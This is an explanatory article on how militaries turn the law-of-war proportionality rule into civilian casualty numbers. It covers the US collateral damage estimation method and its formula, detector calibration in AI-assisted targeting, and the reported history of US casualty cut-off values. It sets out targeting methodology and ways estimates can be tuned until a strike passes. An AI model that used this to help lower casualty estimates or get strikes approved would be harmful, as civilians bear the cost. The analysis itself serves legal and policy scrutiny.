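# Civilian casualty limits in automated military targeting: how proportionality is turned into numbers and how the limits erode

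## Proportionality in the law of war and the steps of a targeting pipeline

Civilian casualty limits are numbers that armed forces use to decide whether an attack may go ahead and how senior the approving officer must be. Before a strike, planners estimate how many civilians it will kill or injure and compare the estimate with the limit in their orders. The limit stands in for the proportionality rule in the law of war, which prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

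Software now does part of the work that comes before this comparison. It picks out vehicles and people in drone video, ranks possible targets and helps estimate the harm. These programs are called decision-support systems because a person still approves the strike. The whole chain, from sensor data to the strike and its review, is called a targeting pipeline. The best-documented examples are American and Israeli.

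### The legal rule

The proportionality rule is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on attacks not to launch such an attack, and to cancel or suspend one once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a Chatham House study, notes that the rule binds them anyway because states generally accept it as customary law.

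Proportionality comes last in a series of tests. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. No military advantage makes it lawful to target anyone else. The rule on precautions then requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to give a warning where circumstances permit. Gillard accepts that armed forces take these steps in varying order, but they must take all of them. A strike can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. For example, if an available smaller bomb would have achieved the same result and killed two fewer civilians, using the larger one breaches the duty of precaution, even if two deaths would not have been excessive. Practitioners with military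 experience, writing in the online law journal Just Security, consider precautions more protective than proportionality on the battlefield because proportionality is so subjective.

Under Article 50(1) of the treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52(3) sets up a similar presumption for houses, schools and other normally civilian objects. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reviewed the negotiating record, military manuals and expert commentaries and found no fixed threshold for how much doubt triggers these presumptions. Speculation is never a sufficient basis for an attack, some doubt is tolerable, and the rest depends on circumstances. The British manual, for instance, gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial".

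The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected a presumption of protected status as customary law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The 2023 revision, quoted in the series, tells commanders to presume protected status unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. One military lawyer objected in the series that legal advisers must now explain this presumption to a commander without being able to state what degree of certainty overcomes it. A commander could mistake a confidence score of 0.90 on a screen for that degree of certainty.

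### Why "excessive" has no unit

Planners can count expected deaths, but they have no comparable measure for the military value of delaying an armoured column or silencing a radar, and no way to convert one into the other. When states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, some delegates complained that the rule compared values with no common measure. Gillard accepts the point and adds that neither side of the comparison allows mathematical precision. She also notes that courts and officials weigh unlike things in other fields, such as individual rights against national security.

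Lawyers do not agree on a verbal standard for "excessive" civilian harm. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, recalls asking a panel at a 2007 training course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on the word. The panelists, an Israeli military legal planner, a Red Cross legal adviser and an American commentator, gave three answers: harm that would "shock the conscience", harm that was "clearly unreasonable", and harm that was just "unreasonable". After serving as a legal adviser in Iraq and reviewing the commentaries and case law, Wright concluded that nobody can define the term.

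Military manuals treat bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city as clearly excessive, and an airstrike on an ammunition depot with one farmer ploughing beside it as clearly acceptable. Between these extremes, proportionality is what Gillard calls "a wide but not indeterminate standard".

The judgement also depends on the civilian harm expected before a strike, not the harm that results. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Later formulations refer to a reasonable commander instead. A strike that kills twenty people may have been lawful if a careful planner would have expected no deaths, and a strike may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody. Less likely harm carries less weight.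 A planner might treat a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people as one expected death, but the rule does not prescribe that calculation.

### The case for a number and the case against

The argument for quantifying starts from the disagreement that Wright found among experts. If three experts hold three standards, two headquarters assessing the same house can reach opposite answers, and neither can show where the other went wrong. Wright wants a set seven-step method to guide the judgement, while conceding that no method will define its key word. Quantifying also helps when staffs have little time to deliberate. The US procedure for estimating civilian casualties, which combines weapon effects with data on buildings and population, is designed to be simple and repeatable for this reason, as the Just Security practitioners explain. A written estimate also lets investigators compare the two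 deaths that planners expected with the nine that occurred and ask what the method missed.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for a commission on military AI launched by the Dutch government, argues against turning proportionality into numbers. She accepts that data tools can improve awareness of a battlefield and sometimes help to protect civilians, but she worries that a casualty estimate looks precise even when its inputs are guesses. A commander who sees the estimate early may stay too close to it when new information points elsewhere (anchoring), and people tend to trust a computer's output over their own doubts (automation bias). Setting a limit in advance also means using one benchmark for a judgement that the law requires case by case. Staff can then come to treat the limit as permission, approving a strike expected to kill four civilians because the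 limit is five. These mechanisms are plausible, but how strongly they affect a working targeting staff is an empirical question.

Most arguments for using numbers support estimating civilian harm. No commander can judge whether harm would be excessive without some idea of how many people are at risk, so refusing to count would protect nobody. The strongest objection is to comparing that estimate with a threshold that someone chose earlier, without knowing the target.

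### Constraints, weights and proxies

Suppose a planner scores each strike by its military gain and subtracts ten points for each expected civilian death. A strike worth 100 points with eight expected deaths scores 20 and goes ahead. If the orders forbid any strike with more than five expected civilian deaths, the same strike cannot go ahead, even if it is worth 1,000 points. Moral philosophers call such a limit a side-constraint, meaning that an action must satisfy it regardless of what the action would achieve.

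If an optimising program puts a weight on civilian deaths, it allows more of them as the military gains rise. If it has only a constraint, it rejects every option above the limit, but it counts five deaths as no worse than none when five is within the limit. A planner who cares about deaths below the limit needs the weight as well.

Distinction is a side-constraint, a limit that no military advantage can override. Proportionality is harder to classify because its prohibition depends on a comparison. A larger military advantage makes more civilian harm lawful, but the attacker may not proceed once the harm is excessive relative to that advantage. Gillard excludes political benefits and damage to civilian morale from the military side of the comparison, so an attacker cannot use them to justify the strike.

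The casualty cut-off value in US doctrine is weaker than either of these prohibitions. It is the casualty estimate above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority, such as a general, who may still approve it.

A fixed number is a proxy for proportionality, whether it bars a strike or only refers it to a higher authority, and it can err in both directions. Under a limit of five expected civilian deaths, a strike on a low-ranking fighter at home that is expected to kill three of his relatives would pass, but it may well be unlawful because killing him would bring so little military advantage. A strike on a launcher about to fire into a crowded town may well be lawful even if it is expected to kill eight civilians, which exceeds the limit. Schmitt and Schauss make the general point that heavy expected harm can be lawful when the anticipated advantage is very high, and slight harm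 unlawful when the advantage is low. Armed forces often set their limits below what the law would allow. NATO's governing council set a limit of zero civilian casualties for its air campaign in Libya, and a strike could easily have violated that policy without violating the law.

A casualty figure also leaves out damage to civilian objects and can miss foreseeable harm that arrives late, both of which the legal test covers. Gillard argues that if an attack on a power station stops the water pumps and people die of disease, those deaths belong in the assessment. A count of people near the explosion would miss them. A limit on each strike also doesn't cap the total over a campaign. Fifty strikes with an estimate of four deaths each all pass a limit of five, though the expected total is 200 deaths. The proportionality rule offers little help because it applies to each attack separately. Gillard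 finds little, if any, support for adding up the harm of separate attacks, but suggests that repeated heavy losses raise the question of whether the attacker took proper precautions.

### One truck, from camera to review

Dorsey lists six phases of the targeting cycle: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Militaries use decision-support software mainly when developing targets, analysing capabilities and carrying out the mission.

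Suppose rockets are hitting a border town and a commander wants the launchers destroyed. The operation already has rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. These rules set a cut-off value of two, so the duty targeting team may approve a strike estimated to cause up to two civilian casualties. The operation also has a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places.

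A drone films a district where a long flatbed truck is parked beside a repair garage. An image-recognition model draws a box around the truck and labels it "rocket launcher, 0.90". The confidence score produced at this step, 0.90, reflects how closely the image matches the launchers in the model's training data. It carries no information about the families living across the lane, so tuning a system for higher scores does not necessarily reduce harm.

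Analysts then have to establish positive identification, which means finding that the truck is the intended lawful target. US rules of engagement in Iraq defined this as "reasonable certainty". When nobody can see the target directly, the rules may call for two forms of verification, and Just Security gives the example of a phone intercept together with earlier intelligence. Here the analysts have an old report of launchers in the district and an intercepted call in which a rocket crew mentions the garage. The nearest entry on the no-strike list is a clinic 400 metres away. A person has made the identification, but the model selected this truck for them to look at, out of perhaps a thousand in the district.

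Planners now count civilians. They watch the street for two days to learn its pattern of life, meaning who is usually there and when. Four people, mechanics and customers, are in the garage by day, and two people live on the ground floor opposite. The estimate is therefore six at noon and falls to two after dark, when the garage empties. The planners also consider a smaller bomb and a different direction of attack, but neither lowers the figure.

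An estimate of two deaths is within the team's authority, so its commander may approve the night strike. The noon strike would have needed a general's approval. Under the tighter rules in the Just Security illustration, an estimate of two would send the decision to a one-star commander. The cut-off value determines only who makes the decision, and that person must still judge whether two deaths would be excessive for one launcher.

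During the strike, the drone has to keep the truck in view. If it loses the truck, the team must identify it again before firing. If a family arrives and the harm would now be excessive, the team must call off the attack. Afterwards, reviewers assess the damage and should also find out who died and what the truck was. Without these checks, the team will repeat the same mistakes in its next estimate, and nobody will learn how often a score of 0.90 is right.

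### Errors and calibration

A detector can label an ordinary truck a launcher (a false positive) or miss a launcher (a false negative). Suppose the district has 1,000 trucks, 20 of which are launchers. If the detector flags 18 of the launchers and 49 of the 980 ordinary trucks, its false positive rate is 5 per cent, but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are right. Operators can raise the score required for a flag. The detector might then flag 12 launchers and 3 ordinary trucks, so 80 per cent of its flags would be right, but it would miss 8 launchers, which could still fire.

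The setting is a choice about whom to put at risk. The same setting also produces a larger share of wrong flags where launchers are rarer. In a quieter district with 2 launchers among 1,000 trucks, the same software at the original setting would produce about 2 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. If analysts gather 100 detections with a score of 0.90 and 90 prove to be launchers, the model is calibrated at that score. If only 60 do, it is overconfident. A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. If 49 of 50 detections are correct in daylight and 41 of 50 at dusk, the total is still 90 out of 100, but 9 of the 50 dusk detections are wrong and could be civilian vehicles.

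Schmitt and Schauss provide a way to see what such an error does to a targeting decision. In their framework, an attack on an uncertain target is justified when

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

Here V_DE is the value of the desired effect and P_DE the probability of achieving it, while V_UH is the value attributed to the unintended harm if the target turns out to be protected, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. Correct identification is one factor in P_DE, and misidentification is one factor in P_UH. If the bomb is equally likely to destroy the truck whether or not it is a launcher, and destroying a launcher always brings the desired effect, the condition simplifies to V_DE × *p* > V_UH × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of correct identification. When *p* is 0.90, the effect must be worth more than one ninth of the harm, and when *p* is 0.60, more than two thirds. If a model outputs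 0.90 when the true probability is 0.60, the threshold applied is therefore one sixth of the correct one.

The two authors warn against using the formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact values on its terms. Because the formula weighs all its terms against each other, a valuable enough target can justify a shaky identification, provided the evidence rises above speculation. The law professor Adil Haque, whose position they discuss and reject, would require an attacker to at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, whatever the stakes. The required certainty rises from that minimum because, in his view, killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than sparing a dangerous one.

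The casualty estimate also leaves out the risk of misidentification. Suppose three men are sleeping in the truck's cab, and the planners count none of them as civilians because they take them for the rocket crew. If the truck is really carrying drainpipes, all three are civilians. The approving officer sees an estimate of two however likely that mistake is. But the expected civilian toll is 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.3, if the true probability that the truck carries rockets is 0.90, and 3.2 if it is 0.60.

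## How the US military estimates civilian casualties before a strike

US planners estimate civilian casualties with a standard procedure called the collateral damage estimation methodology. "Collateral damage" is the military term for incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. The most detailed public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015), an internal instruction that the Pentagon later released. The 2009 edition had replaced an older manual on casualty estimates and a separate no-strike policy. The 2015 edition added lessons from the campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State.

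Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that US commands were using a classified successor by 2021. The Pentagon dropped the casualty cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, but the 2015 text shows how the estimate and the cut-off worked together.

### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs require staff to answer five questions before attacking any target. In plain words, they are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
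2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or dangerous materials within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the expected harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a more senior commander to decide?

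Question 3 applies the duty of precaution before anyone estimates casualties. Question 5 combines the legal judgement with the choice of who makes it. In describing the casualty calculation, the Joint Chiefs repeat only the second part of question 5, whether to refer the decision upward, which requires only comparing two numbers. The calculation doesn't include military advantage, so the commander has to judge separately whether the expected casualties are excessive.

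If nobody has positively identified the target, the process stops. The Joint Chiefs reworded question 1 in 2015 to make clear that the analyst who prepares the estimate only confirms that someone else has made the identification.

### Five levels of analysis

To answer questions 2 and 3, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. The size of the area depends on how far the weapon's effects reach and how far from the target it may land. If they find none, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and they move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the area smaller.

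| Level | What analysts assess | If the result is low | If the result is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | The commander may use almost any of them | Go to level 2 |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | The commander may use only precision-guided weapons | Go to level 3 |
| 3 | A particular weapon and the way it will be used | The commander must use that weapon, or one with a smaller hazard area, as specified | Go to level 4, or in some cases straight to level 5 |
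| 4 | The same, with tighter restrictions and with the construction of nearby buildings taken into account | The commander must keep to those restrictions | Go to level 5 |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | The estimate is within the cut-off value, at least at certain times | The estimate exceeds the cut-off value, and the decision goes to a higher authority |

Civilians can still be at risk when a strike gets a low result at one of the first four levels. At levels 1 to 3, a low result means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, so they assess the risk of damage to buildings instead. If they can predict a crowd outdoors, such as spectators at a football match, they have to count it at level 5.

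Only level 5 produces a casualty estimate. If the garage and the house opposite in the earlier truck example both lay outside the hazard area for a small guided bomb, the analysis would stop at level 3. The commander would see "3 low" rather than a number of people, so the cut-off value would not apply.

A smaller bomb used to meet the restrictions may fail to destroy the target, and a required direction of attack may expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The Joint Chiefs therefore ask commanders to balance the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to their own forces.

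Dual-use facilities, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town, always go to level 5, the casualty estimate. So do targets that are themselves toxic or environmental hazards, and targets near a hazardous site that planners cannot protect. Once a target has gone through level 5, it keeps that classification however low the estimate is. Analysts count everyone inside a dual-use facility as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence. They also count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into shielding a target, and shields whose status they don't know. They leave out voluntary human shields, because the US military regards them as taking a direct part in hostilities.

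### The casualty formula

At level 5, analysts apply one formula to each affected building or outdoor area:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the total floor space multiplied by the fraction of it inside the hazard area. Analysts take the population density, measured in people per 1,000 square feet, from a table for the country or region. The table has separate values for homes, schools, shops and other uses, by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces these tables.

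The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. It is either 1.0, for outdoor areas, dual-use targets and buildings that reach into the inner half of the hazard radius, or 0.25, for buildings that reach only into the outer half. Analysts add up the results for all the affected places, add any human shields, and round up to a whole number.

Take an invented case in which an apartment building with 9,000 square feet of floor space stands next to a weapons store. Half of the building is inside the hazard area, so the affected area is 4,500 square feet. The table gives a density of 4 by night and 2 by day, and the casualty factor is 1.0. The estimates are:

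- night: 4.5 × 4 × 1.0 = 18 casualties
- day: 4.5 × 2 × 1.0 = 9 casualties

With a cut-off value of 10, the night strike fails and the day strike passes. A target counts as low if the estimate is within the cut-off at any of the times considered, so the analyst records this one as "5 low" and adds the restriction "Day attack only". The restriction may protect residents considerably, since it halves the number of people the planners expect to hurt.

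Now suppose the analyst assumes a night density of 2 instead of 4. The night estimate falls to 9, the night strike passes as well, and the restriction disappears. The building and its residents are the same as before. Other inputs have a similar effect:

| Assumption about the night strike | Estimate | With a cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Density 4, half the building affected, factor 1.0 | 18 | Exceeds it |
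| Density 2 instead of 4 | 9 | Passes |
| A quarter of the building affected instead of half | 9 | Passes |
| Factor 0.25 instead of 1.0 | 5 (4.5 rounded up) | Passes |

Analysts can have good reasons to change an input. If they have watched the building for a week and half the apartments stay empty, a density of 2 is more accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to use a ground commander's current assessment where it is more refined than the table, and to record any pattern-of-life data they rely on. The refined estimate holds only as long as the observation continues. But an overly optimistic reading of two nights of drone video would lower the number by the same amount, and a reviewer who saw only the final estimate of 9 couldn't tell which had happened.

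The table's weakness is that its values describe how people normally use buildings. The Joint Chiefs based them on standard maximum densities, so they may well be too high in peacetime. In a war, one apartment building may empty while the next takes in three families per apartment. Israeli planners had the same difficulty estimating occupancy in Gaza after October 2023.

When nearby buildings differ in strength, analysts can assess each one separately or apply the figures for the weakest to all of them, which tends to give a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs ask analysts to choose the method that best fits the situation, apply it consistently, and explain their assumptions to the commander. They also warn staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

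### What a high result does

If the estimate exceeds the cut-off value at every time of day, the target is classed as "5 high". With a cut-off of 8, estimates of 18 at one time of day and 9 at another would both be too high. The secretary of defense or the president then decides whether to approve the strike anyway, unless standing orders delegate that decision to someone of lower rank.

The Joint Chiefs write that nobody should treat the estimation method as "the sole justification to impede or delay fires" against a lawful military target. They also exempt self-defence from all of the method's limits.

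That sentence can be read as harmless, because the Joint Chiefs state that the law of war still applies in full. The law requires a commander who expects excessive harm to call off the attack, whatever the method allows. The sentence has more effect when nobody has yet judged whether the strike is proportionate. If an analyst wants another hour to check who lives in the apartment building, the unfinished estimate is not supposed to hold up the strike on its own.

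The French armed forces adopted the same five levels in their joint doctrine centre CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014). Their method is meant to be interoperable with that of the United States and NATO, and it likewise neither authorises nor prohibits a strike. Unlike the US method, it assigns a decision-making rank to each level, so a target that reaches level 5 needs a more senior officer's decision than one that stops at level 3. The French publication contains no casualty cut-off value.

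French doctrine is also more explicit about risk. The defence staff decides how much risk to civilians is acceptable, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and planners hold that risk constant through levels 1 to 4 by tightening the restrictions on the weapon. At level 5 they can no longer do this, and the approving officer must understand that the strike will cause collateral damage.

Under the US method with a cut-off of 10, a local commander could approve the day strike on the weapons store, which is expected to cause nine casualties. If headquarters raised the cut-off to 20, the same commander could approve the night strike too. French planners would have to refer both strikes to the officer responsible for level 5, whatever the count. The French arrangement therefore depends less on a single number, but it can still be loosened. If the defence staff accepted a higher risk in a particular theatre,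 officers at the lower levels would decide on more targets.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several kinds of harm that the method doesn't cover. Analysts don't count people whose presence they cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. CICDE makes the same exception for civilians who suddenly appear near the target. US analysts also leave out secondary explosions, such as those of ammunition stored in the target, because they have no consistent way to predict them. They also assume the weapon will work as designed.

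Not every attack gets a full analysis. The method is not required for guns and many rockets that tanks and aircraft fire directly at a target. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually as a spoken judgement. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase the risk. Even a full analysis may use old imagery. The Joint Chiefs want images less than 90 days old, but a commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change.

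Several of these gaps were present in a US strike in Mosul, Iraq, on March 17, 2017. An aircraft bombed a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reported from released military documents that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The approving general said that planners made no informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Earlier observation had also suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building.

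The investigating officer concluded that the general didn't know about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had. But John Emery, who has written on algorithms and due care in US targeting, argued that the military had assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties that its own earlier assessments and the nature of urban warfare made foreseeable. A full estimate would probably have counted some people in the building, because the density table gives a figure even when nobody has seen the occupants, but it still wouldn't have included the effect of the planted explosives.

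The most important omission from the Joint Chiefs' method is the risk of misidentifying the target. In a footnote to question 1, the Joint Chiefs report that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. But the casualty estimate is calculated as if the identification were correct, as in the earlier case of the three men asleep in the truck.

The law professor Gregory McNeal, in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for the legal website Lawfare, put numbers on this. He studied the US method through interviews, training materials and official documents, some of them from a lawsuit over targeted killing in which the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military officials, is an exhibit. For US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, he reported civilian casualties in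 less than 1 per cent of the pre-planned operations that followed the method. He divided the causes of those incidents as follows:

- failed positive identification: 70 per cent
- weapon malfunction: 22 per cent
- a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm: 8 per cent

If these figures are right, only 8 out of 100 incidents in which civilians died or were injured followed from a decision to accept harm that planners had foreseen. A lower casualty cut-off value could have made a difference only in those 8. McNeal concludes that the method is a powerful tool for reducing civilian casualties, provided his statistics are accurate.

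The total may be too low. The figures cover pre-planned operations, but McNeal notes that incidents in Afghanistan were more likely when aircraft struck compounds in support of ground troops. The rate also depends on someone finding out that civilians were hurt. And the three causes add up to 100 per cent, so they leave out strikes that hit the right target with a working weapon but kill civilians nobody expected, as happened in Mosul. Larry Lewis, who studies civilian casualties at the research organisation CNA, told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings systematically cause casualties that planners did not anticipate. In McNeal's data, such cases must be rare, missing, or counted as failed identification.

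His finding about identification is easier to accept because it agrees with the Joint Chiefs' footnote. But the two may not be fully independent, since they may use some of the same military reporting.

### Automated tools

Analysts can follow the method by hand with printed tables, but software can look up the radius for a weapon, draw the hazard area on a map, find the no-strike list entries inside it, and do the multiplication. The US military used a tool called DCiDE (Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation). According to a 2019 Air Force document, all the services had to use it to analyse strikes with physical weapons. The Pentagon later built DCiDE into a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), which officials said made the process more streamlined and more automated.

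Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is not an algorithm and that such tools need direct input from trained analysts. That is probably accurate, but the input is also where errors come in, because a person still has to decide what a building is for and how many people are likely to be in it. If an analyst enters an occupied school as a warehouse, the program will apply the population density for warehouses and produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

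Location errors have a similar effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automated tools give valid results only if the no-strike list is plotted accurately, and that coordinates from coarser imagery are not good enough. Suppose a clinic stands 80 metres from a target and the hazard radius is 100 metres. If the database places the clinic 50 metres too far from the target, the program will show an empty hazard area and the analysis may stop at "low". An analyst working by hand could make the same mistake with the same coordinates, but might notice the clinic while studying the image, which someone reading the program's output might not look at.

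### Do the estimates match what happens?

A casualty limit works only if the estimates are roughly right, and in 2021 the Pentagon and its critics disagreed about whether anyone could check them. According to Defense Daily, a 2018 study that Lewis co-wrote found that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A 2010 study for the Joint Staff, which Lewis also worked on, had called for such a check.

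Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics isolating how much a tool such as DCiDE or DIEE reduces civilian casualties. He argued that too many other things affect the outcome, including the enemy's conduct and the military's other precautions. The Pentagon also said it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Lewis strongly disagreed with Howard and considered the statistics both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ.

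Howard and Lewis were partly answering different questions. Howard is right that it would be hard to say how many lives DCiDE has saved, since that requires knowing what would have happened without it. It is easier to check how well the estimates match actual casualties across many strikes. Investigators could take 200 strikes with a combined estimate of 150 casualties and find out whether the real total was closer to 100 or 400. The blast and fragmentation data already draw on weapons tests and combat observations, but Lewis wanted the whole prediction tested, including the assumptions about who is in the building.

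The harder problem is finding out how many people were hurt. Marc Garlasco, a military adviser at the Dutch organisation PAX who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that the US military never compares expected deaths with actual ones. He said the NATO-led force in Afghanistan investigated strikes in person until 2015, and that the Pentagon could do the same because the United Nations had managed to investigate airstrikes in dangerous areas. He also recalled using census figures in 2003 that he was sure were very old, and suggested that mobile phone data could be more current.

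Both critics pointed out that the estimates may be too high or too low. When they are too high, commanders hold back from strikes that would have harmed fewer people than they feared, so the military has its own reason to want the estimates checked. Lewis blamed the lack of progress on there being no office responsible for this work and no money set aside for it.

A check would also have to allow for the cut-off itself, which can select strikes whose harm the analysts underestimated. Suppose 100 planned strikes would each injure or kill 10 civilians. Analysts estimate 6 casualties for half of them and 14 for the other half, so their average estimate of 10 is correct. With a cut-off value of 8, the local commander can approve only the 50 strikes with an estimate of 6. Those strikes have a combined estimate of 300 casualties, but the real number is 500.

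The same thing can happen with a single target when planners try different combinations of time of day, weapon and aim point until an estimate passes. Faster software lets them try more combinations. The duty of precaution requires planners to consider alternatives, and doing so spares civilians if the estimates are accurate. If the estimates contain large errors, the combination that passes is more likely to be one whose estimate is too low.

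## The US casualty cut-off value, 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily in 2021 that US commanders did not really discuss numerical limits on civilian deaths before September 2001. The senior commander, or sometimes a tank crew or fighter pilot, judged whether an attack was proportionate. Gersten traced the change to the armed Predator drone. Its live video reached several headquarters at once, so people who had never taken part in these decisions, especially lawyers, could watch a target and object.

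### The attempt on Mullah Omar

On October 7, 2001, the first night of the US war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. According to Gersten, who ran the Air Force's Predator cell that night, the team had watched Omar for three days and had no doubt who he was. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who commanded the air campaign, tried to order a strike as Omar walked to his car. A lawyer at US Central Command in Tampa, Florida, said the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten thought they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away.

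Other accounts differ. Whittle (2014), in *How We Missed Mullah Omar*, reports that planners had already decided against bombing Omar's compound for fear of killing innocent people. When the convoy stopped at a second building, General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, reserved for himself the decision on whether to bomb it. President George W. Bush and his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had told Franks that they saw civilian deaths as a strategic problem because they could turn potential friends into enemies.

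Woods adds in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* that the Predator did fire, at a vehicle outside the building. The missile killed several bodyguards, and Omar escaped in the confusion. Neither Whittle nor Woods mentions a lawyer's veto, though The Independent relayed an early magazine report that Franks had cited a legal obstacle to bombing the building. Confusion over who controlled the drone seems to have mattered at least as much as legal advice.

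Gersten says that a few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on a "predetermined set of numbers", meant mainly for use against lawyers and others who questioned a commander's authority. He described how a commander would use the numbers: "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

According to Gersten, the two sides had disagreed about who the four people were. A limit of six would have made that question irrelevant, since the strike could have gone ahead even if all four were civilians. It would also have settled proportionality before anyone had seen the target or the people with him. Gersten thinks the idea was flawed because a preset number cannot allow for the confusion and split-second timing of combat. His account is one participant's memory after twenty years, and he plainly resented the lawyers, so it is better evidence of how some officers understood the number than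 of what the conference decided.

### From 30 to zero, and up again

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 expected civilian deaths per strike. Commanders needed approval from Rumsfeld or Bush to exceed it. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeter, called 30 "the magic number" in an interview quoted in AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009). The term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was in use by 2011.

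The military usually classifies these values, so most known figures come from leaks and anonymous officials. The two fullest accounts are Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) and BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

| Campaign or target | Reported cut-off value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | AlterNet |
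| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Iraq, after the surge | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, troop surge around 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, same surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State in Iraq, March 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, by April 2016 | Up to 10 in several areas, more in a few | Military Times |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Defense Daily |

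Both figures for Afghanistan may be right, because the value could vary by target and operation. Gersten said a low-level commander typically had a value of zero. Officials also considered how strongly the local population would react to foreign forces killing civilians. That is a sensible political concern, but it is not part of the legal test, under which a civilian's death counts the same whether or not anyone protests.

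The zero in the table comes from an investigation of a US strike on an Islamic State checkpoint at Hatra in northern Iraq. The strike probably killed four civilians, including a child. Investigators recorded the limit as "NCV = 0". A retired officer told Military Times that commanders had located seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa, Syria, soon after the bombing there began in 2014, but did not strike them because civilians were too close.

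Defense Daily dates the end of the zero limit for most targets to late 2016. The officials who spoke to Military Times described an earlier loosening that began in autumn 2015. By April 2016, commanders could accept up to ten civilian casualties in several areas. Each permission might cover a single city block and last a few hours.

At least one soldier seems to have treated this referral rule as permission to strike. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that a soldier in the special operations drone programme had said, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

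### Moving the decision down

A cut-off value restrains commanders only if the superior who must approve strikes above it sometimes refuses. By 2015 Gersten was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, and some of his strikes needed a value of 14 or 15. He said that his superior, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, eventually told him to stop calling and ask Central Command. Gersten then woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. Gersten told Defense Daily that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

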